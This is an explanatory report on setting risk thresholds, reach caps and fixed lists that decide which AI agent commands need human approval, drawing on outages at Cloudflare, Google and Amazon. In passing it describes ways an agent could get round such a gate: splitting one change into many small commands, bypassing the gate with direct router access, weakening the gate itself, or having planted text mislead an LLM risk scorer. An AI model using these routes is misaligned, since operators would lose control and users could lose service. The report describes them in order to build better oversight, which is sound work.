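# Risk thresholds for human approval of AI commands that affect many users or zones

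## What an approval threshold does

An approval threshold determines which of an AI system's commands a person must review before they take effect. A command is an instruction from the AI system that changes a live system, such as a new routing rule on a telephone network, a restart of a group of cloud servers, or a different heating schedule for a district's public buildings. Software gives each command a risk score, a number that ranks commands by expected harm. Commands that score below the threshold run immediately. A mechanism called the approval gate holds those at or above it until an administrator (someone with the authority to decide) approves or refuses them.

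An approval threshold reserves limited human attention for the commands that seem most likely to need it. It is a compromise between having a person read every command and letting every command run, then repairing the damage later. Reading every command may well be the right choice when an AI system issues only a handful a day, but an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, can issue thousands. Repairing the damage later works tolerably until a command does serious damage, such as cutting off a city.

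### An example network

A hypothetical network operator serves 200,000 users in 40 zones of 5,000 each. A zone is a part of a system that engineers can change separately or that can fail separately, such as a data centre in a cloud service or a district in a city. The operator's AI agent issues 2,000 commands a day. An outage costs $2 per affected user per hour. A review costs $40, which covers the administrator's time and the delay to the command. The operator has two administrators, who can each review 30 requests a day carefully. These figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

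Reviewing every command on this network would take 67 administrators and cost $80,000 a day. The network has two administrators, who can each review 30 requests a day. Together they can cover 3% of the day's commands, so the other 97% must run unreviewed. The 30 requests are each administrator's reviewer capacity, the number a person can review before the catch rate falls. The catch rate is the share of harmful commands sent to a reviewer that the reviewer refuses. Beyond that capacity, approval fatigue sets in, meaning that people scrutinize requests less as they face many, most of them harmless. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer regards the whole model of human review as broken for much this reason.

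### One command, from proposal to decision

Suppose the agent detects congestion in zone 17 and proposes a routing change that would move some traffic onto a spare link. It sends the gate the new settings, the routers they apply to, and preferably a reason and a way to undo the change. The agent must have no other path to the routers, because if it could also log in to them directly, it could change them without approval.

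The software then scores the command. It first works out the command's reach, which is the number of users and zones it can affect. Engineers often call this the blast radius. Here it is one zone and 5,000 users. The software combines the reach with an estimate of how likely the change is to go wrong and how bad the result would be, then compares the resulting score with the threshold. This command scores below the threshold, so the gate passes the change to the routers without human approval, and a log records the score.

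Suppose the agent finds the same congestion pattern elsewhere and addresses the same routing change to all 40 zones. Only the field for the target zones has changed, so any mistake in the settings is still there. But the command now affects 40 zones instead of one, which raises its score above the threshold, and the gate holds it. While it waits, the network stays on its old routes and remains congested, so the delay has a downside even when nothing is wrong with the command. An administrator reads the request and decides whether to release the command to the routers. If the administrator refuses, the command is canceled and the agent has to propose something else.

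If the command was safe all along, the hold was a false alarm and the operator has spent $40 on it. If it was harmful, the operator depends on both the score and the administrator, and either can fail. The share of harmful commands that the whole arrangement stops is a product:

share stopped = share of harmful commands that the gate holds × catch rate

If an approval gate holds 80% of harmful commands for review and the administrator refuses 75% of those, the operator stops 60% of harmful commands. Even a perfect administrator could stop only 80%, because the other 20% score below the threshold and nobody reviews them. With a lower threshold, the gate holds more harmful commands but also sends the administrator more requests. Once the requests exceed what the administrator can handle, the administrator refuses a smaller share of the harmful commands held.

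### Why reach matters

If the routing change contains a fault that cuts users off for an hour, the outage costs $10,000 in zone 17 alone and $400,000 across all 40 zones. The flat rate of $2 per user-hour probably understates the cost of the larger outage. Engineers can borrow capacity or copy a good configuration from the other 39 zones if only one is down, but not if all 40 are, and then they may also have lost the tools they need for the repair.

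Dividing a system into zones is supposed to prevent this, and it works very well if the zones fail independently. If each zone had a 1% chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of all 40 failing together would be 1 in 10^80. A shared cause removes this protection. If every zone loads the same file, and there is a 1% chance that the file is bad enough to stop a zone, the chance of losing all 40 is also 1%.

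Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for other organisations' websites, had a network-wide outage on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to the company's bot-detection module, which reads a configuration file that the company refreshes every few minutes and publishes to its entire network. The next outage began with a change that seemed even less risky. While gradually rolling out another update, engineers switched off an internal testing tool that couldn't handle it. The tool had no effect on customer traffic, but they used a global configuration system that, according to Cloudflare, reaches all its servers within seconds. Servers running an older version of the company's proxy software then returned errors instead of web pages. A risk score based on how the change was distributed would have been high, even though one based on its purpose would have been close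 to zero.

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 is a more awkward case because its engineers had been cautious. According to Google's incident report, as excerpted by Willison (2025), they added new code to Service Control, the system that checks customers' requests against quotas and policies, and released it region by region without trouble. The code contained a fault that only a certain kind of policy change could trigger, and no such change occurred during the rollout, so the faulty part went untested. Two weeks later, a policy change with blank fields triggered it. The database copied the new policy around the world within seconds, and each region then ran the faulty code on its own copy. A score for a command's reach therefore has to include every place the change will be copied to, which may be far more than the places it was addressed to.

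None of these outages began with a command from an AI agent, and neither did the October 2025 disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which automated processes happen to act, erased the regional network address of a widely used AWS database service, and the trouble spread to other parts of AWS. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, explicitly calls this an automation defect and not a case of AI-written code, arguing that blaming every outage on a language model hides the mechanism that made it possible. The evidence on reach therefore comes from ordinary engineering, but it should also apply to AI commands, since a server loads a bad file the same way whoever wrote it.

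### Before, during and after

An approval gate requires a person to approve a command before it runs. People can also supervise a command while it runs or review it afterwards. Operators sometimes describe all three as having a human in the loop, but each protects against different things.

Of these, only approval beforehand can stop a harmful command before the first user loses service. But the administrator has only a prediction of what the command will do. The fault in Google's quota code would have been hard to spot in an approval request, and the policy change that triggered it might have looked routine.

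A supervisor watching a command run has better evidence, namely what is actually happening to the network, but needs time to notice trouble and act. If that takes ten minutes on the example network, a fault in one zone costs about $1,700 and a fault in all of them about $67,000. Supervision suits changes that spread slowly. It does little for a system like Cloudflare's, where, by Cloudflare's own description, a configuration change reaches 90% of servers within seconds; a person can shorten such an outage but cannot contain it. The company's main response was to slow the spread, through controlled rollouts of configuration changes. (Staged rollout means running a change in one or a few zones first and extending it only if they stay healthy.)

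Matt Garman, the head of AWS, leans towards continuous controls of this kind. In a November 2026 blog post, covered in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, he argued that developers should monitor their models continuously and stop them from acting outside set boundaries. He also wrote that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. Limiting permissions prevents an agent from running some commands at all, whereas a threshold lets the agent propose them for a person to approve.

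Reviewing commands after they run cannot undo past outages, but it is still worthwhile. It is the only human review that most commands get (at least 97% on the example network), and it helps the operator find harmful commands that the score ranked too low.

### Amazon's outages of March 2026

The best-known recent argument over these controls concerns Amazon's retail business. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's website had four high-severity incidents in one week. During one of them, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an outage with the same symptoms that month, which drew more than 22,000 user reports on the tracking site Downdetector and which Amazon attributed at the time to "a software code deployment".

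On 10 March Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, reviewed the failures at a weekly operations meeting. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the briefing note, which the Financial Times had seen. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, marked by a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. It also listed, as a contributing factor, new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully worked out safeguards. Roytburg, also citing the Financial Times, reports that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from a document for the meeting before it took place.

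According to the same reporting, Treadwell announced that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* both described the rule as already in force, but they were repeating the Financial Times, so the articles amount to one source.

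Amazon disputes nearly all of this. It says the report of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools is false. It also says the incidents were unrelated, were confined to the retail store's infrastructure, and did not involve AWS. According to Amazon, only one incident involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and none involved AI-written code. Amazon adds that the Financial Times has corrected some of its first assertions. Wharton's commentary *Governing AI Agents* quotes Amazon's explanation about the wiki but still treats the extra senior reviews as something the company introduced.

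Outsiders cannot determine whether the Financial Times or Amazon is right about the rule. The Financial Times worked from internal documents, and Amazon has an obvious interest in the answer because it sells AI tools. But Amazon's denial is specific, and both accounts could be accurate if Treadwell proposed a rule that the company did not adopt.

How much AI was to blame matters less for approval thresholds than it might seem, because Amazon's own explanation is about how widely an error spread. The company says that the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". It gave a similar explanation for an earlier disruption, in December 2025, which Techzine describes as a 13-hour AWS outage after engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make certain changes. In a rebuttal reported by GeekWire,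 Amazon called it a limited disruption to one service in one region and blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), which could have caused the same problem with any tool or with none. That may be a fair defence of Kiro, but in making it Amazon also concedes that nothing stopped a wrong change from reaching the live service.

The Kiro case is closer to an AI command than the March incident, since by Techzine's account the tool made the changes itself. In the March incident, a human was already in the loop but acted on a machine's advice and passed the error on. Requiring approval only for AI-written code would not have stopped that change. The reported sign-off rule has a milder form of the same weakness, because it selects changes by the tool used and the engineer's seniority. A junior engineer would need approval for a trivial AI-assisted edit, while a senior engineer could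 hand-code a change to the entire checkout system and deploy it without approval.

Another measure from the same weeks is closer to a threshold on reach. In documents that CNBC obtained and Roytburg cites, Treadwell wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the scope at roughly 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments, for 90 days. Amazon's denial concerns approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, so it would be consistent with friction that applied to everyone who changed those systems. A list of systems slows a harmless change to the payment service as much as a dangerous one, but it requires no estimate of how likely a change is to fail and applies equally to changes by people and machines.

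## Commands that must wait whatever their score

An operator can apply fixed rules, like Amazon's list of 335 systems, to an AI system's commands. Governments and standards bodies tend to favour such rules over numerical scores.

The gate applies the fixed rules before it uses a score. The agent may not run commands on the never list, even with an administrator's approval. Commands on the always-held list wait for an administrator, however low they would have scored. The operator can also set a reach cap, the largest number of users or zones that a command may affect without approval. The threshold applies only to commands that these rules let through.

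### Fixed lists

Commands that no administrator should approve belong on a never list. Holding them for review would cost the example operator $40 each time, and an inattentive administrator might approve them. The clearest candidates are commands that would weaken the gate, such as raising the threshold, editing the log or giving the agent wider permissions. The operator should enforce the list by withholding the permissions these commands need, because a written rule does not stop an agent that holds the password. In a case study on the open-source agent OpenClaw, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) similarly recommends running critical safeguards, including the kill switch, in a separate layer that the agent cannot tamper with.

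Legitimate commands belong on an always-held list if a risk score is likely to understate their danger. A change to emergency call routing may affect only a few users on a normal day, so a score based mainly on the number of users affected would be low. Deleting backups of router settings would also score low, because it affects nobody until the backups are needed.

A good test for including a command on the list is whether anyone can undo it. SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them, has a strict version of this test that requires dual authentication before any spacecraft command with unrecoverable consequences runs. An operator can't send an engineer to a satellite that has lost contact. However, dual authentication may mean only two proofs of who sent the command, which is weaker than having two people judge whether to send it.

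Ordinary software, not a language model, should sort commands into these lists. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS's guidance for customers who build agents, warns that a language model could wrongly mark a command as low-risk if an attacker has planted misleading text in material that both it and the agent read. AWS would still let a language model offer an opinion, provided that fixed rules check it.

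A list covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Cloudflare's engineers are unlikely to have listed "switch off an internal testing tool" as a dangerous change. A reach cap would have held that change for approval if it counted every server the global configuration system could reach.

### Why a cap helps when failures are rare

A score for expected harm depends on the chance that a command will fail. The operator has little evidence about that chance for the widest commands. Suppose the example network's agent sends five commands a day to all 40 zones. An hour-long outage in every zone costs $400,000. A $40 review by an administrator who never misses a fault pays for itself if more than 1 in 10,000 of these commands would cause such an outage.

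The operator's records will take a very long time to show which side of that line the commands fall on. If each command has a chance p of failing, the chance of n commands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean commands, p could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate the expected loss is $1,200 per command, or 30 times the cost of the review. To rule out a p above 1 in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 clean commands. At five a day, that takes more than 16 years, and the network will have changed several times by then.

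Commands to a single zone are much easier to assess. An hour-long outage there costs $10,000, so a review pays for itself only if more than 0.4% of commands would cause one, and 750 commands without an outage are enough to rule that out. Since nearly all of the agent's 2,000 daily commands go to one or two zones, the operator could have that evidence within a day.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that every command has the same chance of failing, independently of the others. Google's quota code was released in region after region without failing, and more successful releases of the same kind would not have exposed its fault.

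A reach cap avoids the problem because it does not depend on p, the chance of failure. If the cap is two zones, an unreviewed command can cut off at most 10,000 users, and an hour's outage costs at most $20,000, whether p is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The cap only ensures that someone reviews a command before it reaches more than two zones. It does not make failure less likely, and if an administrator approves a faulty command for all 40 zones, all 40 receive it.

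The operator has to choose the cap by deciding how large a loss it will risk without a review, which can't be calculated from the arithmetic above. Suppose it sets a low cap of two zones, and 12 commands a day exceed it, including the five that go everywhere. Holding them all costs $480 a day and uses 12 of the administrators' 60 reviews, and most of the 12 will probably be harmless. Where the operator knows the chance of failure well, a cap is cruder than a score because it holds safe and risky commands alike.

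An agent could also get around a badly defined cap, even by accident, by making the same change in all 40 zones through 40 separate commands, each under the limit. The gate therefore has to add up the zones that one change reaches over a period, such as a day, and hold the command that would take the total past two. As with a score, the total must include any zones to which the system will copy the change. Real zones vary in size, unlike those in the example, so most operators will want one limit on zones and another on users.

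### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems in its high-risk categories. One of these, in Annex III, is critical infrastructure. As adopted in 2024, it covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The words "safety components" narrow the category considerably. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give as examples systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An agent that relieves congestion on a telephone network may well fall outside the category, although that is less clear if its mistakes could cut off emergency calls.

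The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments. The law requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to override or reverse what it does and stop it safely.

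Article 14 does not require a person to approve each command, and it sets no numerical threshold for risk or reach. It requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

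A supervisor with a stop button seems to be enough for slow changes in one zone. It is probably not enough for a command that reaches every zone within seconds, because Article 14 requires oversight that is effective and in proportion to the risk. This is an inference from the article's general wording, and the law leaves each organisation to decide which commands to hold.

According to an annotated online copy of *Article 14*, the duty also will not apply until later, with start dates now set at 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I, which covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

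### Standards and official guidance

Security engineers were asking for a second person's approval long before AI agents existed. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), also known as IEC 62443-3-3, is an international standard for the security of industrial control systems. One optional enhancement to its authorisation requirement is dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process. The standard calls for this only at the highest of four security levels. The organisation chooses its level and decides which actions count as serious, and it must comply with the standard only if a contract or regulator requires it.

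The American equivalent specifies even less. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control on dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve certain privileged commands, but leaves a blank for the organisation to list those commands. A companion control, which SPARTA reproduces, has a similar blank for changes to system components. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, but NIST does not include dual authorisation in any of its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so even agencies have to choose to add it.

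NIST intends dual authorisation to guard against insiders. It suggests rotating approvers so that two of them cannot easily collude. An AI agent with access to live systems resembles an insider in some ways, but it is not one of the two authorised people NIST means. If the agent proposes a command and one administrator approves it, only one person has authorised it. NIST also warns organisations to weigh the risk of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response, since waiting for a second approval could do harm.

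Unlike the previous two documents, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) was written with AI agents in mind. It covers the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and traffic signals. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. When an AI system updates the logic that controls equipment, they recommend adding points where a person can intervene. Safety limits, readings from other sensors or changes in the equipment's state can trigger these points, and operators choose the triggering values.

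The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. An operator following that advice would list safety decisions under "never" for any agent built on a language model. The agencies also recommend returning control to conventional automation if the AI system's performance or safety falls below a set level. This is useful because holding one command at a time does little about an agent that has started to issue bad ones continually. All of the guidance is voluntary.

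Singapore has produced the guidance closest to a list of commands that must always wait for approval. IMDA's 2026 framework for agentic AI recommends that organisations define the points at which an agent needs human approval, and it lists four kinds of trigger: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits that users set for themselves. The framework is not legally binding, and each organisation has to decide what counts as high stakes. A fixed list can handle irreversible actions well enough, but unusual behaviour is harder because a command that is routine once an hour may be alarming 50 times a minute. To detect this, the approval gate has to check the agent's recent activity.

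Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has separate guidance for banks. Wei You Pan, a field chief technology officer at the database company MongoDB, says in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that MAS's guidelines on AI risk urge institutions to match their controls to their exposure and to how they use AI. A second MAS document covers how banks can authorise and record an agent's actions at runtime and escalate them to a person. MAS guidelines generally set out what the regulator expects and carry no penalty of their own.

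Pan suggests that banks decide what to escalate based on the effect on customers, the value at risk, the action's reversibility and its uncertainty. He also cites a McKinsey finding on the cost of escalating too much. Human oversight of one bank's customer-service agent made up 70% to 75% of variable running costs, compared with 20% to 25% for the AI model's usage. Pan's employer sells to companies that build agents, so he has some interest in fewer checkpoints, but the figure does show how easily reviewing commands that must always wait for approval can become the most expensive part of a system.

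### Approval tiers on agent platforms

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, restricts its actions in three ways. It asks the user to confirm before it does anything with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it works only while the user actively watches. It refuses some high-risk tasks outright.

Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building agents, has two tiers of review before an action runs. With user confirmation, the agent pauses before a particular function, shows the user the function's name and settings, and waits for a yes or no. With return of control, the agent passes the proposed action to the customer's application, which can check, change or drop it. The company that builds the agent decides which functions get which tier. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each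 proposed action under a policy the developer writes.

Editing is useful for wide commands. An administrator who is unsure about a change to all 40 zones could cut it to two and see what happens, without making the agent start again. But the edited version is a new command that nobody has checked, so it should go back through the gate.

These tiers depend mostly on the kind of action, and none is defined by how many people it affects. That makes sense for Operator, because the person who clicks "confirm" on an online purchase is usually the one harmed by a mistake. But an administrator who approves a routing change is deciding for up to 200,000 people who will never see the request. AWS partly recognises this difference by recommending Bedrock's built-in confirmations when the approver is also the user, and a separate approval process when reviewers have their own role.

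AWS's suggested baseline would also be unworkable on the example network. It lets agents read data freely but sends even low-risk changes to one reviewer, with stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders. Every command on the network changes a live system, so all 2,000 a day would need a reviewer, and the operator cannot afford the 67 administrators this would require. In its response to a US government consultation, Microsoft argued instead that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

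To reduce the load, AWS suggests letting a reviewer approve a pattern once, so that later commands matching it can run without another review. It advises tying each of these standing approvals to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. Riskier operations should either not qualify or need fresh approval at regular intervals. AWS warns strongly against approving every future command of a given type, because that removes human oversight from the whole class. On the example network, a sensible standing approval might let the agent move traffic in zone 17 onto one named spare link, whereas an approval for "routing changes" would let it move any traffic onto any link.

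### Sorting the example operator's commands

With a cap of two zones, the operator might sort its agent's commands like this:

| Command | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold or change the lists | Never | Weakens the gate |
| Edit or delete the command log | Never | Destroys the evidence for later review |
| Give itself or another agent more permissions | Never | Opens a way around the gate |
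| Change the routing of emergency calls | Always held | Affects few users on most days, but lives depend on it |
| Delete backups of router settings | Always held | Nobody can undo it |
| Make the same routing change in all 40 zones | Always held | Exceeds the cap |
| Update a file that every zone loads | Always held | Exceeds the cap once the system copies it |
| Move traffic onto a spare link in zone 17 | Scored | Affects one zone and is easy to reverse |
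| Restart a group of servers across two zones | Scored | Within the cap, but the risk depends on load and timing |

If the agent tries to run a command on the never list, the gate should block it and alert an administrator. The attempt may be a harmless mistake, but someone may have tampered with the agent.

An attack on the whole network is hard to place in the table. Blocking it means changing every zone at once, which exceeds the cap, but waiting for approval could do more harm than a bad change. The operator can prepare by approving in advance one fixed set of blocking rules that the agent can switch on but not alter. The rules would still affect all 40 zones, so engineers need to test them before an attack and again whenever the network changes.

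If the agent issues three commands a day from the always-held list, besides the 12 that exceed the cap, the fixed rules take up 15 of the administrators' 60 daily reviews. That leaves 45 for the riskiest of the other 1,985 commands, and the operator needs a score to identify them.

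## Scoring a command by its reach and possible harm

A risk score should estimate how much the operator can expect to lose by running a command. That puts the score in dollars, so the operator can compare it directly with the cost of a review. For a command that could cause an outage, the score is the product of four factors:

expected loss = probability of harm × users affected × loss per user-hour × hours to recover

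A command with a 0.5% chance of causing a $40,000 outage has an expected loss of $200. This is an average, since any single run will cost either nothing or $40,000.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of AI agents, has nearly the same formula, which multiplies the probability of harm by its severity and by the scope of what the action affects. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes a quicker version without probability, in which Anthropic's security team multiplies scope by severity to judge the damage a misbehaving agent could do. That suits deciding whether to deploy an agent at all, but it would give a well-tested command the same score as an untested one with the same scope and severity.

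### Four commands on the example network

| Command | Probability of harm | Users | Loss per user-hour | Hours to recover | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart an access point | 0.001 | 50 | $2 | 0.1 | $0.01 |
| Add a firewall rule in one zone | 0.005 | 5,000 | $2 | 0.5 | $25 |
| Change the routing policy in one zone | 0.005 | 5,000 | $2 | 4 | $200 |
| Change the routing policy in all 40 zones | 0.005 | 200,000 | $2 | 4 | $8,000 |

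The firewall rule and the one-zone routing policy differ only in recovery time. An engineer can delete a bad firewall rule remotely, but a bad routing policy may cut off the engineer's own connection, and then someone has to drive to the site.

The probabilities are assumptions, and a real operator's estimates will often be wrong. Fairly large errors can still leave the ranking unchanged because the highest score is 800,000 times the lowest. A tenfold error in any one of these probabilities could swap the two middle commands but would not change the rank of the other two.

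### Estimating the factors

The probability should come from records of similar commands. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) compared 175,000 changes from one year at the Dutch bank ING with the bank's incident records. About 2.4% had caused an incident in the top two of five priority levels. The true share could be higher, since the link between a change and an incident depends on staff recording the cause.

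The Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) counted only major incidents and found far fewer. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) reports about 183 changes that caused major incidents between January 2021 and June 2026, or 33 a year. According to the paper, large financial institutions process hundreds of thousands of changes annually, which would put the rate well below 0.1%. Much of the gap between the banks probably comes from what each counted as harm. An operator needs one definition of harm, so that the probability, users and hours in the formula all describe the same kind of event.

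A type of command that has never failed should not get a failure probability of zero, because that would make the product zero no matter how many users the command affects. The 3/n limit from the calculation for reach caps is a cautious substitute.

The number of users affected includes people outside the zone that the command changes. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI agents respond to risk, treats scale, which is how many things an action touches directly, as separate from system dependency, which is how much else relies on those things. If zones 18 and 19 get all their traffic through zone 17, a routing change in zone 17 affects 15,000 users and scores $600 instead of $200. If zone 18 has a second route, it loses only its backup, and its users count only to the extent that the second route might also fail.

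The loss per user-hour depends on whose losses the operator counts. Refunds may be much smaller than users' own losses from an outage, and a score based on refunds alone will let more dangerous commands through. An average also hides differences between users. In one of Shang and colleagues' scenarios, an agent schedules a computer to shut down at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original version and an intensive care monitor in the altered one.

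Recovery time covers noticing the fault, deciding what to do and undoing the change. Measured times from past incidents and drills are better than official recovery targets, which may never have been tested. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends testing rollback every quarter, because otherwise teams find out during an incident that it is broken.

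Multiplying averages can go wrong if large outages also last longer. Suppose half of the failures from the one-zone routing policy cut off 1,000 users for one hour, and the other half spread to a neighbouring zone and cut off 9,000 users for seven hours. The averages are still 5,000 users and four hours, which multiply to 20,000 user-hours. But the true average is 32,000, so the score should be $320. The remedy is to calculate the loss for each outcome separately:

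expected loss = p₁ × loss₁ + p₂ × loss₂ + …

Even a correct estimate of expected loss does not show how bad the worst case is. If the 40 zones failed independently, the network-wide policy would have an 18% chance of taking down at least one zone, usually at a cost of $40,000. If a shared fault made all the zones fail together, the policy would have a 0.5% chance of causing a $1.6 million outage. The expected loss is $8,000 in both cases. An operator that cannot absorb the larger loss should use a reach cap as well as the score.

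### Permanent damage and danger to life

Some damage can't be repaired, so it has no recovery time. The operator can enter it as a one-off loss in the sum of outcomes. Suppose a firmware update in one zone has a 0.5% chance of causing a half-hour outage, which contributes $25 to the score. It also has a 0.05% chance of permanently breaking 500 devices that cost $200 each, which contributes $50. A formula based only on outages would omit this rarer outcome, which accounts for two-thirds of the $75 total.

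Danger to life is harder to include. Governments put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death when they assess road improvements, and an operator could use such a value. But the operator would rarely know how likely an outage is to kill someone, and a single total would let a small saving for many customers offset a danger to a few. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) makes a related criticism of failure mode and effects analysis, a common engineering method that rates annoyances and safety failures on the same 1-to-10 scale.

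It is probably better to score the expected number of people in danger separately, and hold a command if either score exceeds its limit. The always-held list covers the clearest cases, such as changes to emergency call routing. A leak of customers' personal data may also need its own limit, since nobody can make the data private again.

### Many small commands can carry a large risk

The agent could apply the new routing policy to the whole network by sending 40 commands, one for each zone. Each would score $200. With any threshold above $200 and up to $8,000, the gate would hold the single network-wide command but let the 40 zone commands run, although together they carry the same $8,000 risk.

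The gate can correct this by adding each command's score to the scores of related commands that have already run. With an illustrative threshold of $1,000, the total reaches the threshold at the fifth zone. The gate then holds that command and shows it to the administrator with the four earlier changes. A reach cap that adds up zones works similarly, but a running total also catches a series of different commands within one zone.

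The gate needs a rule for which commands are related. Sensible signs are identical settings, the same equipment or the same task. The total should cover every agent on the network, in case several share the work. Adding up all commands would not help, because if the 2,000 daily commands averaged $5 each, the total would pass $1,000 in under two and a half hours every day.

Old commands eventually have to drop out of the total. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for financial agents, keeps a running risk score for each session and normally multiplies the earlier risk by 0.7 at every turn. It stops doing this once a user shows certain warning signs, such as citing an approval code that does not exist. Without such an exception, if the total for the 40 routing commands shrank by the same factor at every command, it would level off at about $667 and never reach $1,000, however many zones the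 agent changed.

For network commands, it makes more sense to reduce the total after a change has run without trouble. Once the policy has run in four zones for a day without problems, applying it to the fifth is less risky than applying it to the first was. But if the agent sends all 40 commands within a minute, the early zones provide no evidence before the last one changes. No waiting period is completely safe, as Google's two-week-old quota code showed.

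Adding scores also fails when commands interact. Suppose zone 17 has two links to the rest of the network. Taking either one out of service has a tiny expected loss because the other can carry the traffic. Taking out both cuts off 5,000 users, but the two scores still add up to a small total. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that handle email and documents, and proposes organising approvals by the combined consequences of actions instead of by individual action. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes an automated system that uses a model to track the agent's earlier steps and can hold an action that looks harmless if the accumulated risk is high.

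In the example network, the gate should score the second command against the network's current state, with one link already down. In that state, the command is almost certain to cut off a zone, so its score rises.

### Point scores and coloured tables

Many organisations give each factor a few points and add them up instead of estimating probabilities and dollars. The table below shows scores from 1 to 5 on each factor for the four commands and for a fifth, an update to an old access point with 50 users. The update fails half the time, and the access point takes a day to replace.

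| Command | Likelihood | Reach | Recovery | Points | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart an access point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | $0.01 |
| Firewall rule, one zone | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | $25 |
| Routing policy, one zone | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | $200 |
| Routing policy, all 40 zones | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | $8,000 |
| Update the old access point | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | $1,200 |

The old access point ranks first, ahead of a command with more than six times its expected loss. Going from one zone to all 40 multiplies the expected loss by 40 but adds only two points. Krisper explains that such points only show rank order, like places in a race, and that adding or multiplying them has no defined meaning.

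Points work better if each step on every scale represents the same multiple. If each point represents a tenfold increase, adding points is equivalent to multiplying the underlying factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Some error remains because each point covers a tenfold range. With three factors, the products for two commands with the same total can differ by a factor of almost 1,000.

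A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and usually a colour in each cell. Krisper repeats an example based on a US military standard. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour gets a medium rating, and a leak of ten pounds once a week gets a high one. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

A mathematical analysis by Cox (2008), *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also do worse than chance when the more severe hazards are less likely. This could easily be the case for commands on a well-run network, where engineers test the widest changes most carefully.

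Similar scales now appear in tools for AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates whole agents rather than single commands. It has three levels of blast radius, and the highest covers anything enterprise-wide or public-facing. If an operator used that scale for commands, a change to one zone of 5,000 customers and a change to all 40 zones would probably both get the top rating. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) includes a rubric for judging agents' actions that gives the same score to a likely mild harm and a possible severe one.

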